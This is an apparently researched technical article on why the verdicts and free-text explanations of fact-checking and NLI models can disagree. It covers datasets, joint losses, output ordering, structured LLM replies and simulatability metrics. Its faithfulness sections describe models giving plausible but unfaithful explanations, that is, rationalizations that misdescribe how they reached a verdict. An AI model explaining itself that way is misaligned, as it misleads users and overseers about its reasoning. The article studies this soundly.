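# Inconsistency between verdict labels and generated explanations in jointly trained models

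## What it means for a verdict and its explanation to disagree

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether claims are true. A typical system takes a claim and evidence about it and returns a verdict, a label such as supported, refuted or not enough information. Many also return an explanation, a sentence or short paragraph of free text giving a reason for the verdict. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) point out in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that human fact-checkers write such explanations because calling a claim false often fails to persuade people. The survey divides the job into verdict prediction and justification production, which developers can tackle separately or jointly.

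The separate approach trains one model for the verdict and another for the explanation. A joint (or "self-rationalizing") model learns from examples of both outputs and produces both. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, published the first study of how to generate such explanations for fact-checks, and they modelled the task jointly with the verdict. If the same parameters produce the label and the text, one might hope that the text reflects what went into the label. Brand, Roitero and colleagues make this argument for their own joint model in *E-BART*, saying that a system does not describe its own decision process when a second model writes the explanation. Whether joint training achieves this is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what counts as disagreement.

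Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and use small models that researchers fine-tuned, or trained further on one task. Fact-checking has since shifted towards large language models (LLMs), as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), for instance, prompts an LLM with a claim and its evidence and asks for a verdict and an explanation. The earlier models produced the same two outputs, so the question of whether they agree still applies.

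### Natural language inference as a laboratory

Much of the research uses a simpler task, natural language inference (NLI). Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. With the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, these three labels correspond to supported, refuted and not enough information.

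According to Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) in *FEVER*, the main difference between NLI and fact-checking is that an NLI model is given the passage it needs, usually a single sentence, while a fact-checking system has to find its evidence in a large collection of documents. This mostly makes NLI easier to use for studying explanations, because a missed document can't be the cause of a strange explanation, and a person can check a pair of short sentences in seconds.

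The parallel between NLI and fact-checking is weakest at the middle label. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", paired with a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. They wanted annotators to choose "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to use their own world knowledge. But Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) note in *e-SNLI* that the standard NLI data require a good deal of commonsense knowledge. An explanation that relies on common sense is therefore normal in NLI but may be a fault in fact-checking.

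### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in this research.

- e-SNLI adds human explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Camburu and colleagues showed crowdworkers each pair together with its correct label and asked them why the label holds.
- CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) does the same for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, so the "verdict" here is an answer. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected 8,560 explanations for version 1.0, which offers three choices per question, and 10,962 for version 1.11, which offers five.
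- FEVER has 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Its labels are supported, refuted and not enough information. It records evidence sentences but no written explanations.
- e-FEVER, from Stammbach and Ash in 2020, supplies explanations for 67,687 FEVER claims. The language model GPT-3 wrote them, as Brand and colleagues describe.
- PUBHEALTH, from Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, has 11,832 health claims with the labels true, false, mixture and unproven, and explanations in journalists' words.
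- LIAR-PLUS, from Alhindi and colleagues in 2018, attaches justifications to the claims of LIAR, a set of 12,836 statements from the website PolitiFact. LIAR has six labels, which Guo and colleagues describe as degrees of truthfulness.
- AVeriTeC, from Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, has 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. It adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, and each claim comes with a written justification.

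What a model can learn from explanations depends on how they were produced. The crowdworkers behind e-SNLI and CoS-E were given the right answer and wrote a reason for it. For the 4,103 PUBHEALTH claims from the news agencies AP and Reuters, the claim is a headline, the label is always "true", and the "explanation" is the article's opening paragraph, which may not give a reason for the label. AVeriTeC is stricter. An annotator who had not seen the original fact-check chose a verdict and justified it using only the collected evidence. Even then, the justification may go beyond the evidence. For example, given evidence that 33% of a group had been vaccinated by 31 January, an annotator may reason that 50% a day later is unlikely.

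None of these datasets records how a model reaches a verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that nobody could collect such data, because people do not know what goes on inside the model, which is why they need the explanation. A model learns from these texts what explanations written by people look like.

### Three visible failures

The most direct failure is an explanation that does not support its own verdict. E-BART, a single network with one output for the label and another for the text, received the claim that CBS is the network that aired *The Millers*. The evidence gave the dates of the series' run on CBS, and E-BART correctly chose the label "Supports". However, its explanation was that the series "aired on CBS" but that the evidence "does not say whether it was the network that aired it". Someone who saw only the explanation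 would expect the verdict "not enough information".

The relevant evidence was in the input, so it is hard to accept Brand and colleagues' view that this example shows a strength of the model, namely that it can indicate when it has found no relevant evidence. They also cite the example when they report that E-BART's explanations made readers more sceptical, but here readers would be sceptical of a true claim.

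LLMs can fail in the same way. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) has a category for reviews in which the model's verdict is that a program fails its requirements but the rationale supports calling the program correct.

Whether an explanation supports a verdict can depend on the input. In the e-SNLI paper, Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". If the premise is "A woman is in the park", this sentence explains equally well why the premise entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A check that uses only the label and the explanation can go wrong on such cases.

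A different failure appears only when someone compares a model's outputs on two inputs. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) presents a search for inputs that make a model contradict itself. One of the pairs it found has the premise "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair".

| Hypothesis | Verdict | Explanation |
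|---|---|---|
| A guy is outside in the snow. | entailment | Snowboarding is done outside. |
| The guy is outside. | contradiction | Snowboarding is not done outside. |

Each explanation fits its own verdict. If snowboarding were an indoor activity, the premise would count against the man being outside. A test that checks agreement on one input at a time would therefore pass both rows, and a model can score perfectly on that test while contradicting itself from one input to the next. The model here was an explain-then-predict pipeline, not a joint model. One network writes an explanation and a second chooses the label from that explanation alone, so a good fit within each row is to be expected.

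The comparison is usually meaningful only if the two inputs share a context. "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image" conflict only if they describe the same image. In NLI, the premise is the context and the hypothesis varies. Some statements, however, such as "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person", conflict in any context.

Finally, an explanation can contradict itself. Kotonya and Toni call an explanation locally coherent if no sentence in it implies the negation of another. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of LLMs that check Chinese news claims, gives the example of an explanation in which Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid from 2009 to 2018, "a total of 8 years". The study's annotators compared 22,000 explanations from eleven models with the evidence and found 4,891 of them flawed. They filed 314 under logical inconsistency and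 1,703 under fabricated facts, so self-contradiction was a fairly small part of the problem. Of the 314 explanations, 72 accompanied a correct verdict.

The boundaries between these failures are not sharp. E-BART's explanation about *The Millers* fails to support its verdict, but it also nearly contradicts itself, since a series could hardly air on CBS without CBS being the network that aired it.

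### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these failures are visible in the text, but the text doesn't show whether the explanation describes how the model reached its verdict, which is what users usually want to know. Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

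Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. A known flaw of SNLI is that words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise, and Gururangan and colleagues showed that a model that never sees the premise can get 67% of the labels right. The faithful explanation of one of that model's verdicts might be "the hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'". No crowdworker would write that, so a model that learns from crowdworkers' explanations is unlikely to write it either.

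Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because conclusions drawn from different proxies can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore misdescribe it on some inputs. They also rule out human ratings of faithfulness, since these measure plausibility.

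### What agreement and contradiction can prove

Agreement between a verdict and its explanation does not show that the explanation is faithful. The flaw in SNLI suggests one way an unfaithful explanation could still agree with the verdict. In the e-SNLI paper, Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict labels and another to write explanations, giving both only the hypothesis. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 right, while the explanation network scored under 7, even with credit for partly correct answers. This suggests that shortcuts in the hypothesis often give the right label but rarely a correct explanation. A joint model could therefore take its label from a telltale word and base its explanation on a proper reading of both sentences. Whenever the shortcut gave the right label, the two outputs would agree even though the explanation did not describe how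 the model reached its verdict.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large model can learn to assign labels and imitate human explanations, both well, without using any shared information for the two. They quote Narang and colleagues, who had trained such a joint model and warned that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Models can also write explanations for answers they are given. In one experiment, Rajani and colleagues put the answer into the prompt, followed by the word "because", and had a language model continue. They judged the explanations to be of good quality, but called them rationalizations and declined to count them as reasoning.

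Nor does it help much if a model never contradicts itself across inputs, since it could be giving the same false account every time.

Camburu and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, conclude that a contradiction between two explanations reveals an unfaithful explanation, a faulty decision, or both, and that only further investigation can establish which. If both explanations are faithful, the model relied on a statement in one case and on its denial in the other, so it relied on something false at least once. If the model instead decided soundly both times, at least one of the explanations misdescribes what it did.

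Their example is a model that answers questions about a picture. Asked whether there is an animal in it, the model answers yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether there is a Husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. These explanations contradict each other, but both could be faithful. If the picture does contain a dog, the model may have detected it while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. The error would then be in the model's vision.

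In the snowboarding pair, the verdicts contradict each other because the man cannot be both outside in the snow and not outside. At least one verdict must therefore be wrong, regardless of the explanations. Another pair from the same paper is harder to interpret. Given the premise "A hockey player in helmet", the model labelled "They are playing hockey" as entailed, with the explanation that a hockey player in a helmet is playing hockey. It then labelled "A man is playing hockey" as neutral, with the explanation that a hockey player in a helmet need not be playing. These verdicts are compatible, since the player might be a woman. The outputs don't show whether the model reached both verdicts sensibly and gave the wrong reason for the second, or whether it treated the player as playing in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

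## How one model is trained to give both outputs

Even when a model's outputs don't reveal how it reached its verdict, its design can show which output could have influenced the other. Researchers use "joint" for quite different designs. In some, the model processes the input once and then produces the verdict and the explanation without using either to produce the other, while in others one output becomes part of the input for the other. The training procedure varies much less.

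### What the loss measures

During training, a program compares the model's output with the right answer, expresses the error as a number (the loss) and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. A typical joint model has a loss with two parts:

total loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

The researchers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. Both parts are cross-entropies, which means that each is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer:

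label loss = −log p(correct label | input)

explanation loss = −Σ log p(next word of the human explanation | its earlier words, input)

With natural logarithms, the label loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. The sum in the second formula runs over the words of the human explanation. At each word, the program gives the model the human's earlier words, even if the model would have written different ones.

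Neither formula contains the label the model would choose or the explanation it would write. Each term compares one output with a human target, and none compares the two outputs with each other. If the model would produce a contradictory pair, the loss includes the error in each output but no extra penalty for the contradiction.

Some agreement comes from the training data, where the human label and the human explanation normally fit together. A model that reproduced both perfectly would therefore be consistent. But models make errors, and the loss does not require an error in the label to come with a matching error in the explanation.

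The targets can also disagree with each other. In e-FEVER, FEVER's annotators supplied the labels and GPT-3 generated the explanations, returning a default "null" explanation when it classified the evidence as insufficient. Brand and colleagues trained one version of E-BART on the 40,702 examples without null explanations and another on the full training set of 50,000. If annotators had labelled a claim "supports" and GPT-3 had returned a null explanation for it, the full version was trained to output a "supports" label with an explanation that implied the evidence was insufficient.

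The weight α mostly compensates for the difference in size between the two losses. Camburu and colleagues (2018) needed it because their explanation loss was summed over many words and was much larger than the label loss. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on validation data. Atanasova and colleagues weighted the explanation at 0.9 and the verdict at 0.1, which made the two losses roughly equal. Cekinel and Karagoz (2024), in *Explaining Veracity Predictions with Evidence Summarization*, weighted the two equally on PUBHEALTH but used 0.2 for the explanation and 0.8 for the verdict on e-FEVER. They also tried a method that adjusts the weights during training. The weights affect how far the shared parameters are fitted to one task at the expense of the other, but no choice of weights makes the loss compare the two outputs.

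### Verdict and explanation side by side

The 2020 model of Atanasova and colleagues is extractive: it copies sentences instead of writing them. Its input is a claim and the "ruling comments", the article in which a PolitiFact journalist goes through the evidence. These articles average 39 sentences. Nobody had marked which sentences count as the explanation, so for each claim the researchers used as the target the four sentences whose wording overlapped most with the journalist's short justification. The model learns to give each sentence a probability of belonging to that set, and it presents the four sentences with the highest probabilities. A separate output gives probabilities for the six verdict labels.

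Both tasks start from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Above it sits a cross-stitch layer, which mixes the internal representations for the two tasks. If hE is the representation for the explanation and hF the one for the verdict, the layer computes

new hE = aEE·hE + aEF·hF

new hF = aFE·hE + aFF·hF

The model learns the four coefficients. If aEF and aFE are zero, the tasks share nothing above DistilBERT, and the larger these two become, the more each task draws on the other's representation. (In the full model each task has two such representations, one meant for its own features and one for shared features, and further learned weights combine them.)

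So the classifier and the sentence scorer exchange information about the input, but neither receives the other's output, whether the selected label or the list of selected sentences. For example, PolitiFact gave a half-true rating to the claim that the last major oil spill from an American drilling accident happened in 1969. The article mentions two other American spills, both in 1970, that rank among the ten largest of their kind in the world. If the scorer selected the sentence about those spills while the classifier chose "true", no step in the network would compare the sentence with the label.

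Another problem with copying from a journalist's article is that the journalist wrote the sentences to support a particular verdict, so they will tend to support that verdict whatever label the model assigns. When the label is right, the model's outputs appear to agree, but mostly because of what the journalist wrote.

Cekinel and Karagoz's model writes its own explanations using T5, a pretrained network with an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a decoder, which produces text from that representation word by word. The encoder, the only part used for both outputs, processes the claim and the evidence once. The decoder then writes a summary of the evidence, which serves as the explanation, while two small layers compute the label from the same encoder output.

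Cekinel and Karagoz say their model should not count as a post-hoc explainer and that its generated summaries can be considered explanations of its reasoning. Their example is the claim "Study says too many Americans still drink too much", which has the label "true". The model's summary includes the words "Americans are still drinking too much alcohol, even if they don't drink at all". This fits the label, although it makes little sense. But the decoder had no access to the label and the classifier had no access to the summary, so the fit shows only that the two parts produced compatible outputs from the same representation.

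### What independence costs

Let x be the input, y the verdict and e the explanation. In a model with separate heads, as in the two designs above, the probability of a particular pair of outputs is

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x)

This means that, for a given input, the verdict and the explanation are chosen independently, even though both depend on the same encoder. After training, the same input always produces the same encoder output, so that output cannot carry any information about which label the classifier picked.

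Suppose that a model gives a claim a 60% probability of being "supported" and 40% of being "refuted", and that its explanations argue for the two sides in the same proportions. If the verdict and explanation heads sample independently, the verdict is "supported" while the explanation argues for "refuted" in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases. The reverse happens in another 24%, so the outputs disagree 48% of the time. In general, if one side has probability p, the disagreement rate is 2p(1 − p). The rate is 18% for a 90/10 split and reaches its maximum of 50% for an even split.

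The alternative is to generate one output after the other:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

Here the explanation depends on the verdict the model has chosen. If this dependence is perfect, a model that samples "refuted" always generates an explanation that supports "refuted", and the disagreement rate is zero even at 60/40. The formula allows this dependence but does not guarantee it. A decoder may ignore the verdict, in which case p(e | x, y) equals p(e | x) and the disagreement rate is again 48%. If it ignored the verdict a quarter of the time, the rate would be 12%.

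Most classifiers return the most probable label rather than sampling one, and many text generators likewise take the most probable word at each step, which is known as greedy decoding. If both heads are at 60/40 in favour of "supported", both produce that verdict every time, and the outputs agree. A shared encoder also helps, since any fact it loses is missing for both heads, so their errors may match.

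Under greedy decoding, if the two heads disagree on an input, they disagree on it in every run. For example, the classifier may lean 55/45 towards "supported" while the explanation head leans 55/45 the other way. This can happen because the heads have their own parameters and learn from different targets.

Text adds another difficulty, because the same conclusion can be worded in many ways. Suppose six explanations supporting the claim each have a probability of 10%, and a single sentence refuting it has 40%. A search for the most probable sentence returns the refutation, while a classifier with the same 60/40 split returns "supported". This problem could affect E-BART, whose decoder uses beam search, which keeps several partial sentences in play and looks for a highly probable whole. Conditioning the explanation on the verdict would solve it, since all of the probability would then lie on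 explanations for the chosen side.

### Verdict first, then explanation

Camburu and colleagues' 2018 predict-and-explain model uses one network to encode the premise and the hypothesis as vectors u and v. It then combines u, v, their absolute difference and their element-wise product into a longer vector. A classifier computes the label from this vector, and a decoder receives the same vector at every step as it generates the explanation. The model connects the explanation to the label by placing the label, as a single word, at the start of the explanation. This word is the correct label during training and the classifier's predicted label afterwards.

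Giving the decoder access to the correct label during training encourages it to use the label, although the loss still does not compare the two outputs. If the input supports only a 60/40 prediction of which side the human explanation will take, a decoder that ignores the label has an average loss of about 0.67 on that question. A decoder that uses the label can reduce this loss to zero, because the correct label reveals the side. The incentive is weaker on training examples where the input already makes the label obvious.

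The decoder is trained only on correct labels, so it may later receive a combination it has not been trained on, such as two sentences that plainly contradict each other and the label "entailment". Its explanation can then match the sentences and contradict the label, or match the label and misdescribe the sentences.

Camburu and colleagues describe a case in which the model wrongly labelled an entailment pair as neutral and gave an explanation that suited "neutral". They attribute the error to the network missing the words "facing the camera" in the premise. The explanation might have matched the label because of the label word, or because the vector that both parts used lacked the missed information. The model got 80 of the first 100 test labels right, but the researchers marked only 34.68% of the explanations for those 80 as correct.

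In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) removed the separate classifier. Their model, a version of T5, writes the label and the explanation as one piece of text. For a film review, the input begins "explain sentiment:" and the target output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". If the input omits "explain", the target is just "negative". This lets the researchers mix examples that have explanations with examples that have only labels.

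The training loss is the usual one for text, the sum of the cross-entropies for each token in the target (tokens are the words or word fragments that the model processes). Since the label comes first, this is the label loss plus the explanation loss, with no separate weights. If the label is one token and the explanation is 20 tokens, the label contributes one of about 21 terms.

WT5 generates the label first and then conditions the explanation on it, so the model has the form p(y | x) · p(e | x, y). Because the model generates text from left to right and cannot revise earlier output, the explanation cannot change the label. The explanation may draw on the same internal computation that produced the label, but neither the architecture nor the loss requires it to.

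This is why good conditioning does not make an explanation faithful. In the 60/40 example, chance decides the verdict. A perfectly conditioned explanation then argues for "supported" in six runs out of ten and for "refuted" in the other four, without ever having to mention the 60/40 split. The label might instead come from a telltale word in the hypothesis, which the explanation need not mention either. In both cases, a reader would find nothing wrong with the label and explanation.

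Narang and colleagues justify their approach by comparing models with people, whose decision processes are also hidden but who are still asked for their reasons. They warn that models, much like humans, may make up explanations, so their approach does not guarantee that an explanation gives the specific reasons for a prediction. They set out to train models to communicate better, which is a more modest aim than exposing how a model decides.

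### Explanation first, then verdict

The same probability can be split in the other order:

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict pipeline, which produced the snowboarding pair, goes further and removes x from the last term, so the verdict depends only on the explanation. They trained its two networks separately. The first never receives a label, and the second gets 96.83% of labels right when given human explanations. The pipeline is not a joint model, but it shows the strongest possible connection between explanation and label. Camburu and colleagues remark in their 2019 paper that an attack that changes this model's explanation very probably changes its label too.

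The design is more transparent than WT5 in one respect, because a reader can see the second network's entire input, but the first network remains opaque. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that the first network must implicitly predict a label before it can generate an explanation, even though it was not trained on labels. They also point out that an explanation should depend on the question as well as the input. If annotators had marked up the same text for several tasks, a generator that receives only the text would produce the same explanation for all of them.

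Discarding the input can also reduce accuracy. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This explanation was written to be read with the question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues trained models on human explanations from CoS-E v1.11, a model given only the explanation and answer choices reached 68.63% accuracy, compared with 80.84% for one also given the question. On e-SNLI the gap was about one point, probably because its annotators were asked to write self-contained explanations.

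In the 2018 experiments, explain-then-predict had lower label accuracy than predict-and-explain (81.71% against 83.96%), but many more of its explanations were correct (64.27% against 34.68%). The order can't be credited with the whole improvement, because this explain-then-predict model also had an attention mechanism, which lets the decoder consult individual words of the input. Without attention, 49.8% of explain-then-predict's explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues had also selected the predict-and-explain model for its label accuracy alone, and the explain-then-predict models for how well they predicted the human explanations.

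E-BART also produces the explanation before the label but keeps the input available for both. It builds on BART, which, like T5, has an encoder and a decoder. The decoder writes the whole explanation, and a small classifier then computes the label from the decoder's internal state at the end of the text. Brand and colleagues chose this position because each decoder step has access only to what precedes it, so only the last state can reflect the whole text. The decoder also has access to the encoded claim and evidence throughout, so the verdict can depend on the explanation, on the evidence directly, or on both.

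This helps explain the *Millers* example, in which E-BART's explanation pointed to "not enough information" but its label was "Supports". If the classifier had relied entirely on the explanation's conclusion, it should have chosen a different label. The label presumably came from information about the evidence that remained in the decoder's state.

The two outputs were consistent on another claim, that *Marnie* was directed by someone who was "The Master of Nothing". The explanation was that the film's director, Alfred Hitchcock, was "The Master of Suspense", and the label was "Refutes". The dataset's label was "not enough info", which Brand and colleagues consider a mistake.

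E-BART's classifier gets little training on bad explanations. During training, the decoder receives the target explanation, and the classifier learns to predict the label from the resulting decoder state. In use, the decoder receives its own generated text instead, which may be defective. Predict-and-explain has the reverse problem, since its decoder learns from correct labels but may receive a wrong one in use.

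The order also complicates Brand and colleagues' argument that a single model describes its own decision. E-BART writes its explanation before it computes the label, so the explanation cannot describe a decision already made. It may help to cause the verdict, which would be a good reason to show it to users.

### Structured replies from language models

Current language models usually need no special training on pairs of verdicts and explanations. A developer describes the reply as a set of named fields, often in JSON format, and the model fills them in. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checking judges that return a verdict, an assessment of each passage of evidence, a list of cited passages and a written justification, among other things.

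The model writes the fields one after another, so their order determines which output can influence which. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* says that Gemini 2.5 and later models output fields in the order the developer lists them. In *Structured output JSON reorder in playground*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes OpenAI documentation that says the same, but complains that OpenAI's testing page sometimes rearranged the fields when saving. Such a bug would make a system designed to explain first give its verdict first, possibly without anyone noticing.

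A developer can also accidentally recreate separate heads by asking for the verdict in one request and the explanation in another that doesn't mention the verdict. The two outputs are then independent given the input, even though the same parameters produced both. Greedy decoding does not fully solve this problem. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent identical requests about 293 claims to the same model twice, with randomness turned off, 20 verdicts changed. *Beyond Verdicts* runs every input three times to measure this kind of variation.

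A single reply can still be inconsistent. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a model checking the claim that Labor Day "is incapable of" honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model was given a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The claim's negative wording may have caused the error, since the evidence does support the claim's opposite.

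In a separate comparison, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence on all 293 claims. In 27 replies from eight of the models, just under 1% of the judgements, the verdict was "supported" or "refuted" while every passage the model had assessed with confidence pointed the other way. The rate is low, but there is no obvious reason why a model that conditions properly on its own earlier output should do this at all. The verdict seems to have come early in the replies, because the researchers mention that some replies that hit the length limit had stated one at the start. A model that writes "supported" before working through the evidence cannot go back and correct the verdict.

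Putting the explanation first would allow a correction, and several experiments have tested what else it changes. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), three models answered survey questions about affordable housing, either directly or after a brief explanation. The answers given after an explanation matched the direct answers in 79.4% of cases for Qwen 2.5, 70.3% for Phi-4 and 64.7% for Gemma 3. Because these questions have no correct answer, the result shows that the order affects the answers but not which order is better.

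*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested both orders on 500 AVeriTeC claims, mainly to study masked diffusion models, which do not have to write from left to right. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) used e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI with an image as the premise. It kept the instructions the same and changed only the order of the two fields. The table shows accuracy for AVeriTeC and the F1 score on contradictions for e-SNLI-VE. The F1 score combines the share of contradictions a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one.

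| Model | Task | Verdict first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | AVeriTeC | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | AVeriTeC | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | e-SNLI-VE | 52.1 | 79.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | e-SNLI-VE | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | e-SNLI-VE | 88.4 | 87.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned | e-SNLI-VE | 86.4 | 83.5 |

Neither order is consistently better. The differences on AVeriTeC are small and come from single runs. Qwen3-8B also had its extended thinking mode on, so the order should matter less because the model could reason before writing either field. The large differences are in the two image models without fine-tuning, where Qwen scored higher with the explanation first and the other model scored higher with the verdict first. Explanation-first replies broke the required format more often, which may account for some of these differences but could hardly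 explain Qwen's higher score in that order.

Liang and colleagues trained the fine-tuned versions on both orders at once. The loss adds the cross-entropy of the sequence "explanation, answer" to that of "answer, explanation", with the same explanation in both. In probability theory, both orders are ways of writing p(y, e | x), so they should imply the same verdicts. But a language model learns each order separately, and nothing forces the two to match. Qwen gave the same answer in both orders for 58.1% of the contradictions before fine-tuning and 93.5% afterwards. Part of this increase follows from accuracy alone, because two answers that are usually right will usually be the same.

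Liang and colleagues treat it as evidence of faithfulness when a model gives the same answer whether it explains before or after answering. They argue that the order should make little difference if the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. But an explanation that contributes to the verdict might well change it when it comes first, while one that contributes nothing would not. Their own results include a model whose explanations contribute nothing. Asked which of two images matched a caption, LLaVA nearly always picked the first. When the second image was correct, LLaVA gave the same answer whether it explained first or answered first 98.7% of the time, and was right in 0.8% of cases.

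## Scoring agreement by predicting the verdict from the explanation

Neither the loss nor the order of the outputs guarantees that a verdict and its explanation agree, so researchers have to measure agreement afterwards. Most often, they hide the verdict and test whether a reader can infer it from the explanation. This reader, called the simulator, can be a person but is usually a second language model, because paying people to read thousands of explanations is expensive.

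### Judge accuracy and simulatability

The simplest score is judge accuracy, the percentage of the model's verdicts that the simulator predicts correctly. Brand and colleagues used a judge of this kind to test E-BART. A simulator given only the explanation may fail because the explanation makes sense only alongside the input, as with the CoS-E explanation about a hamburger with friends. If it is also given the input, it may predict the verdict from the input alone.

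In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues had several T5 models label sentence pairs from SNLI and explain the labels. A simulator that saw both the sentences and the explanation predicted at least 93% of the labels for every model. However, one T5 model can usually predict another's label from the sentences alone, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed.

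Simulatability subtracts what the simulator could have guessed anyway:

simulatability = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

Suppose a model has checked 100 claims. A simulator correctly predicts 70 of the verdicts from the claims and evidence alone, and 85 when it also sees the explanations, so simulatability is 15 points. These totals could come from a simulator that is right both times on 65 claims, wrong both times on 10, right only with the explanation on 20, and right only without it on 5. The 20 claims score +1 each, the 5 score −1 each, and the other 75 score 0.

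A score of −1 can indicate that the label and the explanation disagree. One CoS-E question asks when people buy more products. The label is "economic boom", but the crowdworker's explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options. Hase and colleagues' simulator predicted the label correctly from the question alone but got it wrong after reading the explanation, so the explanation scored −1. E-BART's explanation about *The Millers* would presumably score −1 too, since the evidence points to "supports" and the explanation points to "not enough information".

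A score of 0 is much less informative. On the 65 claims that the simulator gets right both times, the explanation might be excellent or so vague that the simulator relies on the evidence instead.

### Predicting the correct label instead

Wiegreffe and colleagues used simulators that predict the correct label instead of the one the model chose. They did this because some of their experiments added so much noise to the model's input that its output became gibberish, leaving no verdict to predict. Their score is still accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. One of the researchers scored 60 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the time.

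Scoring the simulator against the correct labels instead of the model's verdicts does not measure agreement. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 claims right, every explanation clearly supports the model's verdict, and the simulator always follows the explanation. The simulator then predicts all 100 verdicts but only 80 correct labels. If it could predict 85 correct labels from the input alone, the score is 80 − 85 = −5, even though every explanation agrees with its verdict. The score can also rise when the explanation and verdict disagree, because an explanation that supports the correct label helps the simulator predict it even if the model chose the wrong one.

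Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may come from poor explanations or from poor verdicts. Their joint model scored −6.21 on CoS-E v1.0, where human explanations scored 21.26, but the score alone does not show which of the two caused the low result.

Predicting correctness makes sense if the aim is to protect readers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether a reader can tell from an LLM's justification if the answer is correct. Under this measure, a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer counts against the model, even though the explanation and the answer agree. Larger models and further training did not consistently improve the results.

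### Label leakage

The explanation "The claim is false because it is false" lets any reader predict the verdict but gives no reason for it. It agrees perfectly with the label, so it is not a failure if only agreement matters. But simulatability can't distinguish it from an explanation that leads the reader to the verdict through evidence.

Hase and colleagues therefore try to separate the effect of leakage from that of the rest of the explanation. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the verdict from the explanation alone. This definition covers bare restatements of the verdict, but also real reasons such as "A girl is not a boy", which by itself suggests "contradiction". By this test, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and about 85% of those in CoS-E leak. They do not consider leakage a defect in itself.

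Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) computes simulatability separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and takes the plain average:

LAS = ½ × (simulatability of leaking items + simulatability of non-leaking items)

The 100 invented claims might divide like this:

| Simulator's prediction | Leaking | Non-leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Right only with the explanation | 18 | 2 |
| Right only without it | 0 | 5 |
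| Right both times | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong both times | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

Simulatability is 18/80, or 22.5 points, for the leaking group and (2 − 5)/20, or −15 points, for the non-leaking group. LAS is the average of these, 3.75 points, compared with 15 before the adjustment.

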